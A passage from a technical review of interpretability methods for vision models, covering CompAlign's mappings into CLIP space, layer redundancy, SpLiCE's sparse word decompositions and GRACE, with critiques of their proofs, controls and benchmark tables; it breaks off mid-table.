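To rule this out, Balasubramanian and colleagues require that if $u$ is no longer than $v$, then $f_i(u)$ is no longer than $f_i(v)$. They require the same when different components' maps act on the two vectors. Their theorem shows that these conditions force $f_i^{\top} f_i = kI$, with the same constant $k$ for every component. The proof is short:

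1. If $u$ and $v$ have equal length, each is no longer than the other, so their images must also have equal length.
2. Each map therefore stretches all vectors by a single factor.
3. Comparing two components' maps on the same vector shows that they share this factor, $c$.
4. Dot products depend only on lengths, since $u \cdot v = \frac{1}{4}(\|u+v\|^2 - \|u-v\|^2)$, so each map multiplies every dot product by $c^2$. This gives $k = c^2$.

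(The published proof has a plus sign where this identity needs a minus, but the conclusion holds.)

The conditions can't hold exactly if the map goes to a smaller space. A map from DeiT's 768 dimensions to a Base CLIP model's 512 must send some nonzero vectors to zero.

A more serious problem is that a rotation preserves lengths but can change meanings, for example by turning a shape direction into a texture direction. The loss depends only on the sum of the mapped contributions. Suppose two redundant components always write the same vector. If the map rotates one by 60 degrees and the other by −60 degrees, their sum still points the same way, so the loss is unchanged and the penalty is zero. But the two components would get different descriptions, even though their original outputs are identical.

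Separate maps can even recover information that the model discards. If one component adds 1 for stripes and another subtracts 1, the final representation contains nothing about stripes. If the second component's map flips its sign, which the penalty allows, the total changes from 0 to 2.

### What the check on DeiT supports

DeiT's classifier has one vector for each ImageNet class, so the model's components can be described without CLIP. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TextSpan on these class vectors and used each component's top ten class names as the reference. They then mapped the components into CLIP's space, ran TextSpan with CLIP's embeddings of the same names, and counted exact matches with the reference.

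| Method | Share of names that match | Cosine distance to CLIP's embedding |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all components | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Separate maps without the penalty | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| CompAlign | 0.185 | 0.17 |

Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. A match rate of 0.185 means fewer than two of the ten names agree on average. Two lists of ten names drawn at random from 1,000 would have an average match rate of 0.01, so the maps carry over information about DeiT's components, but the rate is too low to trust any individual word.

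In the published example, the reference list for one component includes "wardrobe", "medicine cabinet", "desk" and "bathtub", which suggests household interiors. CompAlign's list shares "bathtub", "dining table" and "shoji screen" with it and adds "filing cabinet" and "bookstore", but also "snorkel", "red wolf" and "Norwich Terrier". A reader might guess the theme from CompAlign's list, but would have to ignore about half of it.

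Exact matching is strict, since "bookcase" gets no credit for "library". TextSpan also chooses greedily, so a small difference in the first round can change the rest of the list. Even a perfect map might therefore score well below 1. Running TextSpan on the reference vectors with two different sets of images and comparing the lists would give an idea of the highest realistic score. Comparing each mapped list with the reference list for a *different* component would give a lower benchmark, because some class names may appear on many lists whatever the component does.

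The evidence for the penalty is modest. If the check covered all 65 components, the improvement from 0.155 to 0.185 is about 20 names out of 650, and the paper gives no error bars.

Separate maps fit CLIP more closely than a single map does, but this doesn't show that they describe DeiT better. They should fit better anyway, because they have about 8,400 independent numbers per image to work with, even allowing for the limit of 64 dimensions per head, while a single map has 768. The researchers also trained the maps on ImageNet's validation images, which they later used to score components.

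DeiT is also a favourable case because it was trained on the classes whose names the check uses. The check doesn't test words for texture or location, or any model trained without labels.

### Ranking components by property

Balasubramanian and colleagues found no simple one-to-one match between components and properties, so they score every component for every property instead of giving each a label. They describe a property with a few phrases. For location, these are "sea", "beach", "forest", "desert", "city", "sky" and "marsh". They make the phrases' embeddings perpendicular to one another, which gives directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$, and compute

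$$s_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{corr}\left( \langle f_i(c_i),\, b_j \rangle,\; \Big\langle \sum_m f_m(c_m),\, b_j \Big\rangle \right)$$

where the correlation runs over images. A component scores highly if its output along the property's directions rises and falls with the whole representation's.

The score does not depend on the size of a contribution. A component that always supplies 1% of the total would get a perfect 1, although removing it would change almost nothing. Each component is also part of the total it is compared with, so even 66 unrelated components of equal variance would each score about 0.12.

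To validate the score, the researchers compared its ranking of components with one based on how well each component's similarity to a phrase correlates with the similarity of CLIP's own image embedding to that phrase. Averaged over properties, the two rankings' correlation ranged from 0.68 for DeiT to 0.85 for MaxViT. This shows that the score is consistent, but not that it describes the components correctly. CompAlign trains the mapped contributions to add up to CLIP's embedding, so the two rankings should agree even if the maps misdescribe the model.

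### Redundancy in models trained on ImageNet

In a separate experiment that didn't need the maps, Balasubramanian and colleagues mean-ablated the layers' direct contributions, working from the last layer towards the first, and measured ImageNet accuracy.

In CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy quickly fell to zero once the last few layers were removed. In DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT, which were trained on ImageNet, it reached zero only after more than half the layers were removed. Removing MaxViT's last four layers barely changed its accuracy. The researchers conclude that models trained on ImageNet store features useful for ImageNet classification redundantly across layers.

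Training data may matter more here than labels, because DINO and DINOv2 were both trained without labels but behaved differently. The two models differ in more than their training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Many components encode the same property, especially in the ImageNet models. In Swin and MaxViT, single components respond only weakly to any property, but combinations of them encode it well. Describing one head with a list of words would therefore reveal less about these models than about CLIP. CompAlign's maps are also least certain when components are redundant, as the example with two rotated components shows.

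### Whether the words describe the model

A linear map can fit well even if two models don't share concepts. Suppose a component responds to water, and most of the water in the images used to fit the map has a waterbird on it. The best map may send the component's output partly towards CLIP's "waterbird", because a waterbird is usually present when the component responds. The component then gets the wrong label, and only images that show one without the other would reveal the error.

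Research on model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer, gives similar reasons for caution. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that they could join small networks with high accuracy even when the first network's layer came from a much later stage than the second's. They suspect that the trained layer finds a different representation that happens to give similar results. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that even networks trained to use different visual cues can be joined, and calls the resulting similarity misleading. CompAlign has a stricter target, because the mapped vector has to match CLIP's embedding, not just lead to the right class, but it could fail in the same way.

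Names assigned using CLIP also reflect its mistakes. In *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (2024), a CLIP-based method found fitting words for nine of the ten handwritten digits but described "one" as "makefile".

Balasubramanian and colleagues' best evidence against the worry comes from experiments that use the maps only to *choose* components. They picked components that scored much higher for one property than for any other, then used those components' original, unmapped outputs to search for similar images. For a handbag with a leopard print, such components from DINO, DeiT or Swin retrieve images that share the chosen property but not the overall appearance. The "pattern" components retrieve leopards, and the "fabric" components retrieve other glossy bags. The researchers conclude that the specialization exists in the model and isn't a product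 of the alignment. However, these are selected examples, and the researchers adjusted the number of components for each image.

They also averaged out ten location components in each model and tested it on a new version of Waterbirds. The table shows DINO's accuracy.

| Bird and background | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 98.5% | 94.4% |
| Waterbird on land | 80.0% | 91.1% |
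| Landbird on water | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Landbird on land | 98.2% | 95.6% |

Accuracy rose where the background was misleading and fell where it was helpful, as expected if the components carry information about the background. Worst-group accuracy improved in all six models tested, by 1.1 points in DINOv2 and 23.7 in CLIP. But the experiment had no control with random components. In Gandelsman and colleagues' version of the test, averaging random heads raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy by 10 points. DINO's gain of 11.1 points is therefore weaker evidence for the location label than it looks, though the pattern across the four groups still supports that label.

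*TextCAM* (2025) tests the worry more directly on computer-generated images of red or blue cubes and balls. One classifier had to recognize shape, and another had to recognize colour. For the same red ball, the correct word was "ball" for the first classifier and "red" for the second. The method chose correctly every time, so its words depended on the classifier and not only on the image. This was an easy case, because there were six words to choose from and the two properties were cleanly separated.

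Descriptions are less reliable as reasons for a prediction. In *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) moved a classifier's features slightly in the direction that made them more similar to a description and checked whether the predicted class's score rose. For the top description from Moayeri and colleagues' method, the score fell in 35% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. For random descriptions related to the class, it fell in 62% to 86%.

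The descriptions may be true despite these failures. "Perched on a branch" may correctly describe what a model represents about a bird without being a reason to call it a brambling. The test also uses the same kind of linear map to turn a text into a direction, so the map could cause some of the failures. Yamauchi and colleagues criticize CompAlign on similar grounds but didn't test it.

An untrained network would be a useful control. If CompAlign described its components as coherently as it describes a trained network's, the coherence would have to come from CLIP and the maps. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) includes a random network for reference in its stitching experiments.

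### Reducing the dependence on CLIP

Some newer methods give CLIP a smaller role. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, use CLIP to score how well each region of an image matches each of 25 phrases. They keep these scores fixed and learn which direction in the classifier's own activations goes with each phrase:

$$\bar{A} \approx S W^{\top}$$

Here $\bar{A}$ holds the activations at each location, $S$ the CLIP scores and $W$ one direction per phrase. For a new image, the method keeps $W$ and estimates the scores from the classifier's activations, without CLIP. Adding or removing the most important directions strongly affects the classifier's predictions. This test can't confirm the directions' names, though, because swapping two names would leave its results unchanged.

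Another option is to train a text encoder for the vision model itself, as *DINOv3* (2025) does with a method from *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024). The vision model stays frozen while the new text encoder learns to match images with their captions. This avoids CLIP but still has the problem of a learned translation, because training also adds two transformer layers on top of the vision model. A head's output can reach the text space through these layers as well as directly, so its description would partly reflect what the layers learned. *Talking to DINO* (2024) keeps CLIP's text encoder and learns to map its embeddings into DINOv2's patch space, which leaves the patch vectors unchanged.

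Researchers can also compare a vision model with a text model without learning a map between them. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) computes the similarity between every pair of words in a vocabulary within each model, then compares the two tables of similarities. If "wolf" is closer to "dog" than to "teapot" in both, a learned map can't have produced that agreement. This method can test whether a vision model organizes concepts as language does, but it doesn't describe what a particular head or neuron contributes.

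## Writing an image embedding as a sparse sum of words

Describing heads or neurons requires access to values inside the network, but researchers can describe a finished image embedding without them by finding a few words whose text embeddings add up to it. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that turns an embedding of 512 numbers into a list of perhaps 20 weighted words. SpLiCE needs no training. It uses only the final embedding, so it works with convolutional image encoders as well as vision transformers.

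The table shows the leading words that Bhalla and colleagues published for three photographs from MS-COCO.

| What the photograph shows | Leading words | Their weights, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| An orange with an unhappy face and a knife stuck in it | "vitamin c", "oranges", "fresh orange", "depression", "unhappy" | 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04, 0.04 |
| A horse and a foal on a beach | "wild horses", "blackandwhite bw", "mare", "beach sand", "horse" | 0.10, 0.08, 0.07, 0.03, 0.02 |
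| A cat looking at a bathtub | "cat", "shower", "tabby cat", "scratching", "shampoo" | 0.05, 0.05, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 |

The words mostly fit the pictures. In a user study, people found SpLiCE's words relevant to the model's prediction and more informative than earlier methods' explanations. But people can't compare the words with the vector, only with the picture, so their ratings don't show how well the words match what CLIP encoded. The lists also have odd gaps. None of the seven words published for the first photograph refers to a knife, and "horse" gets a weight of only 0.02 in a picture of two horses.

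### The vocabulary and the averages

Bhalla and colleagues take their concept vocabulary from the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. They filter out sexual and other unsafe material and keep the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases. They also remove near-duplicates, so that no two entries have text embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They drop a two-word phrase if its embedding is that close to the average of its two words' embeddings, because the separate words already cover it.

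With a vocabulary of common caption words, researchers don't have to ask experts or a language model which concepts matter for a task. They can use the same vocabulary to describe any image, and it includes words that nobody would have thought to test.

The modality gap would prevent a direct fit, because a sum of word embeddings with nonnegative weights can't leave the cone that contains the text embeddings. SpLiCE therefore centres the two kinds of embedding separately:

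$$z = \frac{z_{\text{img}} - \mu_{\text{img}}}{\| z_{\text{img}} - \mu_{\text{img}} \|}, \qquad c_j = \frac{t_j - \mu_{\text{con}}}{\| t_j - \mu_{\text{con}} \|}$$

Here $z_{\text{img}}$ is the image embedding and $\mu_{\text{img}}$ is the average image embedding over MS-COCO. The text embedding of vocabulary entry $j$ is $t_j$, and $\mu_{\text{con}}$ is the average text embedding over the vocabulary.

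To check what this subtraction removes, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the image average into uncentred words and got "closeup", "flickr" and "posed". They conclude that the average mostly encodes that the input is a photograph. Because the average is taken over MS-COCO, which contains everyday photographs, SpLiCE describes how an image differs from a typical everyday photograph. If the average were taken over X-rays instead, words that fit every X-ray would probably disappear from the lists.

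### Fitting the weights

Ideally, SpLiCE would find the smallest set of words whose weighted sum has a cosine similarity of at least $1 - \epsilon$ with $z$. Searching every combination of 15,000 entries is impossible, so it solves an easier problem:

$$\min_{w \ge 0} \; \| Cw - z \|^2 + 2\lambda \| w \|_1$$

The columns of $C$ are the centred word embeddings, and $w$ holds one weight per word. The first term measures the error of the sum. The second is an L1 penalty on the total weight, which sets most weights to exactly zero. This kind of fit is called the Lasso. The problem is convex, so a solver can find the objective's global minimum, which the greedy selection in TextSpan and SITH can't guarantee.

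A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list. Bhalla and colleagues usually set $\lambda$ to about 0.2, which leaves 15 to 30 words, because earlier research found that people best understand explanations with fewer than 32 concepts.

For example, let $z$ = (0.8, 0.6), "dog" = (1, 0), "grass" = (0, 1) and $\lambda$ = 0.2. The objective is

$$(w_{\text{dog}} - 0.8)^2 + (w_{\text{grass}} - 0.6)^2 + 0.4\,(w_{\text{dog}} + w_{\text{grass}})$$

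Setting the derivative for "dog" to zero gives $2(w_{\text{dog}} - 0.8) + 0.4 = 0$, so its weight is 0.6. The same step for "grass" gives 0.4. The penalty lowers both weights by 0.2. The sum (0.6, 0.4) is shorter than $z$ but points in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.998. If $\lambda$ were 0.6, "grass" would have a weight of 0, "dog" would have a weight of 0.2, and the cosine similarity would fall to 0.8.

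Now add the phrase "dog park" to the vocabulary at (0.8, 0.6). Its cosine similarity with "dog" is 0.8, so the rule against near-duplicates would keep both. SpLiCE gives "dog park" a weight of 0.8 and the other two words nothing:

| Words used | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" 0.6, "grass" 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| "dog park" 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

An embedding can therefore contain the concept "dog" even when the word's weight is zero. In the beach photograph, "wild horses" and "mare" probably account for most of what "horse" would have explained. This overlap between words may also be why SpLiCE's lists consist mainly of nouns. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that a noun often covers an adjective too, as "lemon" covers both "yellow" and "fruit".

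To turn the weights back into an image embedding, SpLiCE rescales $Cw$ to length 1, adds the average $\mu_{\text{img}}$ and rescales the result. The published formula omits the first rescaling, though the paper's text includes it. Without that step, the average would dominate the reconstruction, because the fitted sums are short vectors.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't return exactly the original embedding. Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, point out that centring and then rescaling an embedding discards its distance from the average. Storing that distance as one extra number allows a more accurate reconstruction.

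### Why the weights are nonnegative

Bhalla and colleagues don't allow negative weights because most concepts have no opposite. Subtracting "night" might mean "day", but subtracting "tiger" has no clear meaning. Gandelsman and colleagues allowed negative weights when they described neurons, but those weights were hard to interpret.

Antonyms don't point in opposite directions in CLIP's joint space. Across 71 pairs, the average cosine similarity was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after it, whereas opposite directions would give a value close to −1. Antonyms are nearly perpendicular after centring, so subtracting one word adds almost none of the other.

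Putting "not" in front of a word doesn't produce its opposite either. Words and their negated forms had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 before centring and 0.61 after. Adding "not tiger" to the vocabulary would therefore give SpLiCE another entry that partly means "tiger", rather than a way to express that no tiger is present.

Requiring nonnegative weights makes the fit less accurate when the vocabulary lacks a needed word. Suppose one axis of the joint space means yellow and another means fruit, with "lemon" at (0.8, 0.6) and "fruit" at (0, 1). Without a word for yellow, describing a yellow car would require "lemon" minus some "fruit". SpLiCE can't subtract, so it would add "lemon" and leave an error in the fruit direction. Including "yellow" in the vocabulary removes this error. Nonnegative weights are therefore easiest to justify when the vocabulary is broad.

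Nonnegative weights also don't guarantee that every listed word describes the image. The fit adds any word that reduces the error by more than the penalty, including words whose meaning only partly matches the image.

### When a sum of words could be exact

Bhalla and colleagues give four conditions under which a sparse sum of this kind would reproduce an image embedding exactly:

1. Each image or text involves only a few of all possible concepts.
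2. CLIP's embeddings depend on those concepts and not on incidental details, such as lighting, camera orientation or the choice between synonyms.
3. The embeddings are linear in the concepts, so each concept adds a fixed vector multiplied by how prevalent it is.
4. An image and a text with the same concepts get the same embedding.

The proof uses linearity to write the image embedding as a weighted sum with one vector per concept. Because the two encoders agree, each concept's text vector can replace its image vector. The sum has few terms because the image involves few concepts. The published proof also needs a fifth condition, that the embedding of a concept's name is that concept's text vector.

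Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that CLIP meets these conditions exactly. The modality gap violates the condition that the encoders agree, and centring corrects only the average difference between image and text embeddings. An image embedding can still differ from the embedding of a perfect caption in ways that vary from image to image.

CLIP also encodes some of the details that it would have to leave out. For example, TextSpan's lists for ViT-L/14 include sepia tones and camera distance. The condition on names fails for concepts missing from the vocabulary and for ambiguous words. For ImageNet's "face powder" class, one of SpLiCE's most common words is "benefit", a cosmetics brand that appears in the photographs.

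Bhalla and colleagues tested linearity by putting one image in the top left quarter of a blank frame and another in the bottom right, then embedding the combined picture and each original image. They then looked for the two weights that made a weighted sum of the separate embeddings closest to the combined one. For text, they did the same with two captions joined end to end.

| Inputs | Weight of first | Weight of second | Cosine similarity |
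|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| MIT States | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| MS-COCO captions | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The combined embedding is therefore roughly the average of the two. Some similarity would arise by chance, because all image embeddings share a common offset. A rough calculation from the ImageNet averages gives a cosine similarity of about 0.34 between the two images in a pair, and about 0.4 between the best weighted sum of their embeddings and an unrelated third image. The measured 0.76 is well above that but still leaves about 42% of the combined embedding's squared length unexplained. Part of the remainder may represent the blank half of the frame.

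Placing two pictures side by side is also an easy test of linearity, because the contents of one picture have no relation to the contents of the other. A sum of words has no order, so "dog", "cat" and "chasing" add up to the same embedding whichever animal is chasing the other. The test doesn't measure how much of an ordinary scene's embedding depends on such relations.

### Good classification, poor reconstruction

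Bhalla and colleagues compared zero-shot accuracy before and after replacing each image embedding with its SpLiCE reconstruction. They used OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 for their main experiments. With 20 to 35 words per image, the results on four datasets were:

| Dataset | Original embedding | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 (ten broad classes) | 96% | 96% |
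| VOC 2007 (objects in everyday scenes) | 92% | 83% |

They call the drop minor, which fits three of the datasets better than VOC 2007, where accuracy falls by nine points.

Fewer than five words gave accuracy similar to the full embedding's on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, and on MIT States, which shows objects in different conditions. ImageNet needed more words. Many of its classes are animal breeds such as "Boston bull", which a few common words can't describe well. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy significantly.

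With 512 words per image, SpLiCE matched the original accuracy of 55.2% on ImageNet and slightly exceeded it on the other two datasets. At that length, the list has as many weights as the embedding has numbers, so it no longer simplifies the embedding.

The reconstructions resemble the original vectors much less than these accuracies suggest. As a control, Bhalla and colleagues replaced the words with 10,000 random vectors. The words gave barely better cosine similarity to the original embeddings than the random vectors did, but classified the images far better. A vocabulary of 10,000 directions learned from MS-COCO images gave closer reconstructions than the words but lower zero-shot accuracy.

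As with the word lists for neurons, a large pool makes a fairly close fit easy, whatever its entries mean. By a rough calculation, greedily picking 30 of 10,000 random directions in a 512-dimensional space could recover almost 60% of a vector's squared length, a cosine similarity of about 0.77. SpLiCE's penalty changes its choices somewhat, but the same principle applies. A moderate reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that the chosen words mean anything.

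Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the results occur because SpLiCE captures the semantic information in an embedding and leaves out the rest. If so, CLIP's embeddings must contain a good deal of non-semantic information, contrary to the second of their four conditions.

The test itself may account for part of the difference, as it could for SITH's reconstructions. If a class name is in the vocabulary, an image that matches it well will tend to include that word in its decomposition. The reconstruction then points towards the right class even if it has lost all other information about the image.

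Searching for images by caption is harder than classifying them, because captions mention details that class names leave out. Among 1,024 MS-COCO images, using about 50 words per image reduced the share of correct images in the top five results by about 15%. The word vocabulary did best below about 30 words per image, and the directions learned from images did best with longer lists.

The accuracy of classifiers trained on the decompositions is less informative about what the words leave out, because it can stay the same even when information is lost. On MIT States, accuracy was 88.3% both with four words per image and with the original 512-number embeddings.

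The size of the vocabulary matters more than its source. On CIFAR-100, 10,000 words from MS-COCO captions performed almost the same as 10,000 from LAION. Cutting either list to 5,000 words left the cosine similarity unchanged but lowered zero-shot accuracy. The main results also held for an OpenAI model with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, argue that reconstruction errors are unavoidable if a fixed vocabulary can't express CLIP's true concepts. They prove that the error is at least $\sigma\delta$, where $\sigma$ depends on how strongly the images use the true concepts and $\delta$ is the smallest distance between the true concept directions and any weighted sums of vocabulary embeddings.

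However, the theorem probably doesn't explain SpLiCE's errors, because it allows any number of words and negative weights. With 15,000 entries in a 512-dimensional space, such sums can almost certainly reach every direction, so $\delta$ is zero and the theorem permits a perfect reconstruction. SpLiCE's errors come from using few words and only nonnegative weights. Methods that learn their directions from many images do reconstruct embeddings more closely. Zhao and colleagues found this with their own method, and the Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* reports it for sparse autoencoders.

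### Summarizing a dataset

The weights, averaged over many images, describe a whole class or dataset. Bhalla and colleagues did this for the "woman" and "man" classes of CIFAR-100. "Bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for women. For men, the only clothing-related words in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel".

They then looked at the photographs and found women in bikinis in at least 8 of the 100 test images for "woman". SpLiCE pointed to a real bias in a widely used dataset without anyone labeling the clothing or deciding in advance to check for it.

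The top concepts for ImageNet's "kimono" class misleadingly include "doll", although every photograph in the class shows a real person. CLIP may associate kimonos with dolls because of the captions it learned from. A class summary therefore mixes facts about the images with CLIP's associations, and someone has to look at the images to tell them apart.

Waterbirds provides a check with a known answer, because its training images mostly pair landbirds with land and waterbirds with water, while its validation and test images are more balanced. The average weights for "bamboo" reflect this design:

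| Class | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 0.0196 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Waterbirds | 0.0007 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

In the training images, the weight is 28 times as large for landbirds as for waterbirds. In the other two sets, it is nearly equal for the two classes. In a collection of car photographs, SpLiCE's weights for "yellow" and "convertible" also generally rose and fell with the actual share of yellow cars and convertibles among the cars from each year.

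### Removing a concept from an embedding

To remove a concept, a user sets its weight to zero and reconstructs the embedding from the remaining words. Bhalla and colleagues set the weights of words for glasses to zero in embeddings of images from CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. They then measured how accurately zero-shot classification detected glasses and gender. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50 for glasses.

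| Embedding | Glasses | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP embedding | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| SpLiCE reconstruction | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Reconstruction without glasses | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The edit is selective, because it lowers accuracy for glasses by 19 points and for gender by only one. But accuracy for glasses is still 0.69, so the reconstruction still contains some information about them. This is probably because other words on the list partly point in the same direction. In the earlier "dog park" example, setting the weight of "dog" to zero would change nothing, since that weight was already zero.

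Even a score of 0.50 wouldn't prove that the information was gone, because zero-shot classification uses only the text directions for glasses. A classifier trained on the edited embeddings might still find traces of glasses in other directions. Anyone who needs a face recognition system to ignore glasses should train such a classifier as a test.

Bhalla and colleagues also edited classifiers that take SpLiCE's weights as input. When they removed the dependence on the glasses concept, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.59 for detecting glasses and from 0.89 to 0.85 for classifying gender.

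On Waterbirds, removing "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every phrase containing "forest" from a bird classifier raised its accuracy for waterbirds on land from 0.48 to 0.60 and lowered its accuracy for landbirds on land only from 0.98 to 0.97. The paper gives no results for removing random words, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement depends on choosing land-related words. Random edits to CLIP's heads have also raised worst-group accuracy in some models.

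### Describing learned prompts

Researchers have since applied SpLiCE to embeddings that don't come from images. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) uses it to describe embeddings of geographic locations. Kamiya and colleagues (2026) used it on CLIP's text embeddings to study what changes when a computer learns a prompt instead of a person writing one.

CoOp (Context Optimization) replaces the wording "A photo of a" with vectors that it adjusts on labelled images. The resulting prompt classifies better but no longer corresponds to readable words. Kamiya and colleagues trained CoOp on 11 datasets with 16 images per class, then decomposed each class's text embedding before and after training. Both embeddings come from the text encoder, so centring them requires only one average.

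On average, only 1.6 of a class's top ten words stayed in the top ten after training, and 6.8 fell below rank 100. The change was largest for EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. For its "annual crop land" class, the words "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top ten, and "defend" and "baseman" entered. In a dataset of cars, "fiat" and "convertible" stayed near the top for a Fiat 500 convertible, but "typewriter" moved up.

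The top ten words are a small part of each learned prompt's description, because the full decompositions use about 450 words each to reach a cosine similarity of 0.98. These results therefore don't show that the learned prompt for crop land is about baseball. Kamiya and colleagues also caution that related words can replace one another in the fit, so part of the turnover may come from SpLiCE rather than from CoOp.

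"Baseman" also rises for the class "lined" in a texture dataset, though that class has little in common with farmland. The word may offset a change that CoOp makes to many prompts regardless of class. Subtracting the average change across a dataset's classes before decomposing the embeddings would help separate this shared change from what CoOp learned about crops.

Datasets whose words changed more also tended to gain more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.64. But there are only 11 datasets, and EuroSAT, which gained 60.3 percentage points, may strongly influence the correlation. A useful control would be to decompose two ordinary prompts, such as "A photo of a dog" and "A picture of a dog". If their top ten words also differed a lot, the low figure of 1.6 would be weak evidence about the effect of prompt learning.

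## Learning the word decomposition across many images

SpLiCE solves a separate optimization problem for each image and reuses nothing from one image to the next. Other methods learn part of the decomposition from a large collection of images and then reuse it. Describing a new image can then take a single matrix multiplication, and training can correct for systematic differences between image and text embeddings. The risk is that a learned direction named "feathers" may come to represent something else, whereas SpLiCE always represents the word by its own text embedding (apart from the centring).

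### Learning how to weight fixed words

Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, introduced GRACE, which keeps the words' text embeddings and learns how to weight them. It computes the cosine similarity between the image embedding $z$ and each word embedding $c_j$. It then multiplies this by a gate $g_j(z)$ between 0 and 1, which a small neural network computes from the image embedding. The weights and the reconstruction are

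$$w_j = \frac{\exp(g_j(z)\cos(z, c_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(g_k(z)\cos(z, c_k)/\tau)}, \qquad \tilde{z} = \sum_j w_j\, c_j\, Q$$

where $Q$ is a learned rotation, possibly with a reflection. It moves the word embeddings towards the region of the image embeddings and keeps all the angles between words. The gates reduce repetition among synonyms. Without them, the 25 strongest words for a typical ImageNet class fell into 9 groups of related words, compared with 16 groups with them.

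GRACE doesn't try to copy each image embedding exactly. For a batch of images, with embeddings scaled to length 1 and stacked in $Z$, it minimizes

$$\sum_i -\log \frac{\exp(\tilde{z}_i \cdot z_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\tilde{z}_i \cdot z_k/\tau)} \; + \; \| \tilde{Z}\tilde{Z}^{\top} - ZZ^{\top} \|_F^2$$

The first term makes each reconstruction more similar to its own image than to the others. The second encourages the reconstructions to keep the original similarities between images. A third favours concentrated weights, and a fourth favours similar words for images of the same class, so training uses ImageNet's labels.

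A gate can only shrink a word's score, so no word can rank highly unless its text embedding resembles the image embedding. This ties the weights to the names more firmly than the rotation alone would. But GRACE also inherits any faults that raw similarity has as a sign that a concept is present.

The weights are less sparse than SpLiCE's because this formula never gives a word a weight of exactly zero. CLIP's similarity for a matching image and text is usually around 0.3. At the published temperature of 0.05, a word with that similarity and an open gate gets about 400 ($e^6$) times the weight of a word with a closed gate. In the vocabulary of 18,490 entries, 30 such words would get only about 40% of the total weight. The rest would be spread almost evenly over thousands of unused words and act as a constant offset.

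Peirone and colleagues trained GRACE on ImageNet with CLIP's ViT-B/32 and compared it with SpLiCE and EXPLAIN-R. EXPLAIN-R, from 2025, takes its concepts from captions that a separate model writes for each image. It then learns a vector from those concepts that reproduces CLIP's image-text similarities. The table gives classification accuracy and the share of correct first results for retrieval, both in percent. The figures in brackets measure how well each method preserves the original embedding's predictions.

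| Test | CLIP | SpLiCE | EXPLAIN-R | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.9 | 42.9 (51.3) | 50.8 (50.2) | 48.0 (60.2) |
| Flowers102 | 63.4 | – (26.1) | 15.5 (16.6) | 32.1 (41.8) |
| Food101 | 80.9 | – (51.8) | 45.9 (45.8) | 62.7 (66.8) |
| Flickr30k, finding the caption | 67.2 | 36.4 (40.3) | 45.7 (44.5) | 48.5 (55.2) |
| Flickr30k, finding the image | 63.6 | 36.8 (40.5) | 49.3 (42.5) | 42.8 (51.8) |
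| MS-COCO, finding the caption | 51.9 | 32.3 (38.1) | 44.2 (46.7) | 41.8 (54.8) |
| MS-COCO, finding the image | 47.5 | 29.9 (38.3) | 47.4 (39.7) | 33.6 (47.4) |

GRACE preserves CLIP's predictions best in every row, but it still loses about half of CLIP's accuracy on flowers. EXPLAIN-R is almost three points more accurate than GRACE on ImageNet, although the paper claims that GRACE consistently beats both methods at classification.

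Accuracy alone is a poor test of an explanation, as the last row shows. EXPLAIN-R finds the right image almost exactly as often as CLIP does, yet it preserves CLIP's results less well than GRACE does. Some of its correct answers probably come from the captioning model, so its concepts may describe what is in the picture rather than what CLIP encoded.

The source of the concepts also accounts for part of GRACE's lead. EXPLAIN-R beat GRACE on ImageNet in accuracy (52.5%) and preservation (67.7%) when Peirone and colleagues gave it the words most similar to the image embedding instead of words from captions. GRACE stayed ahead on flowers, food and both retrieval datasets, so its training seems to transfer better.

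In an experiment with videos, Peirone and colleagues tested the drawbacks of changing the word embeddings. They varied the map they applied to the embeddings and measured how well the reconstructions preserved the original video search results, and how closely differences between two videos' word weights matched people's similarity ratings.

| Map applied to the words | Original results preserved | Correlation with people's ratings |
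|---|---|---|
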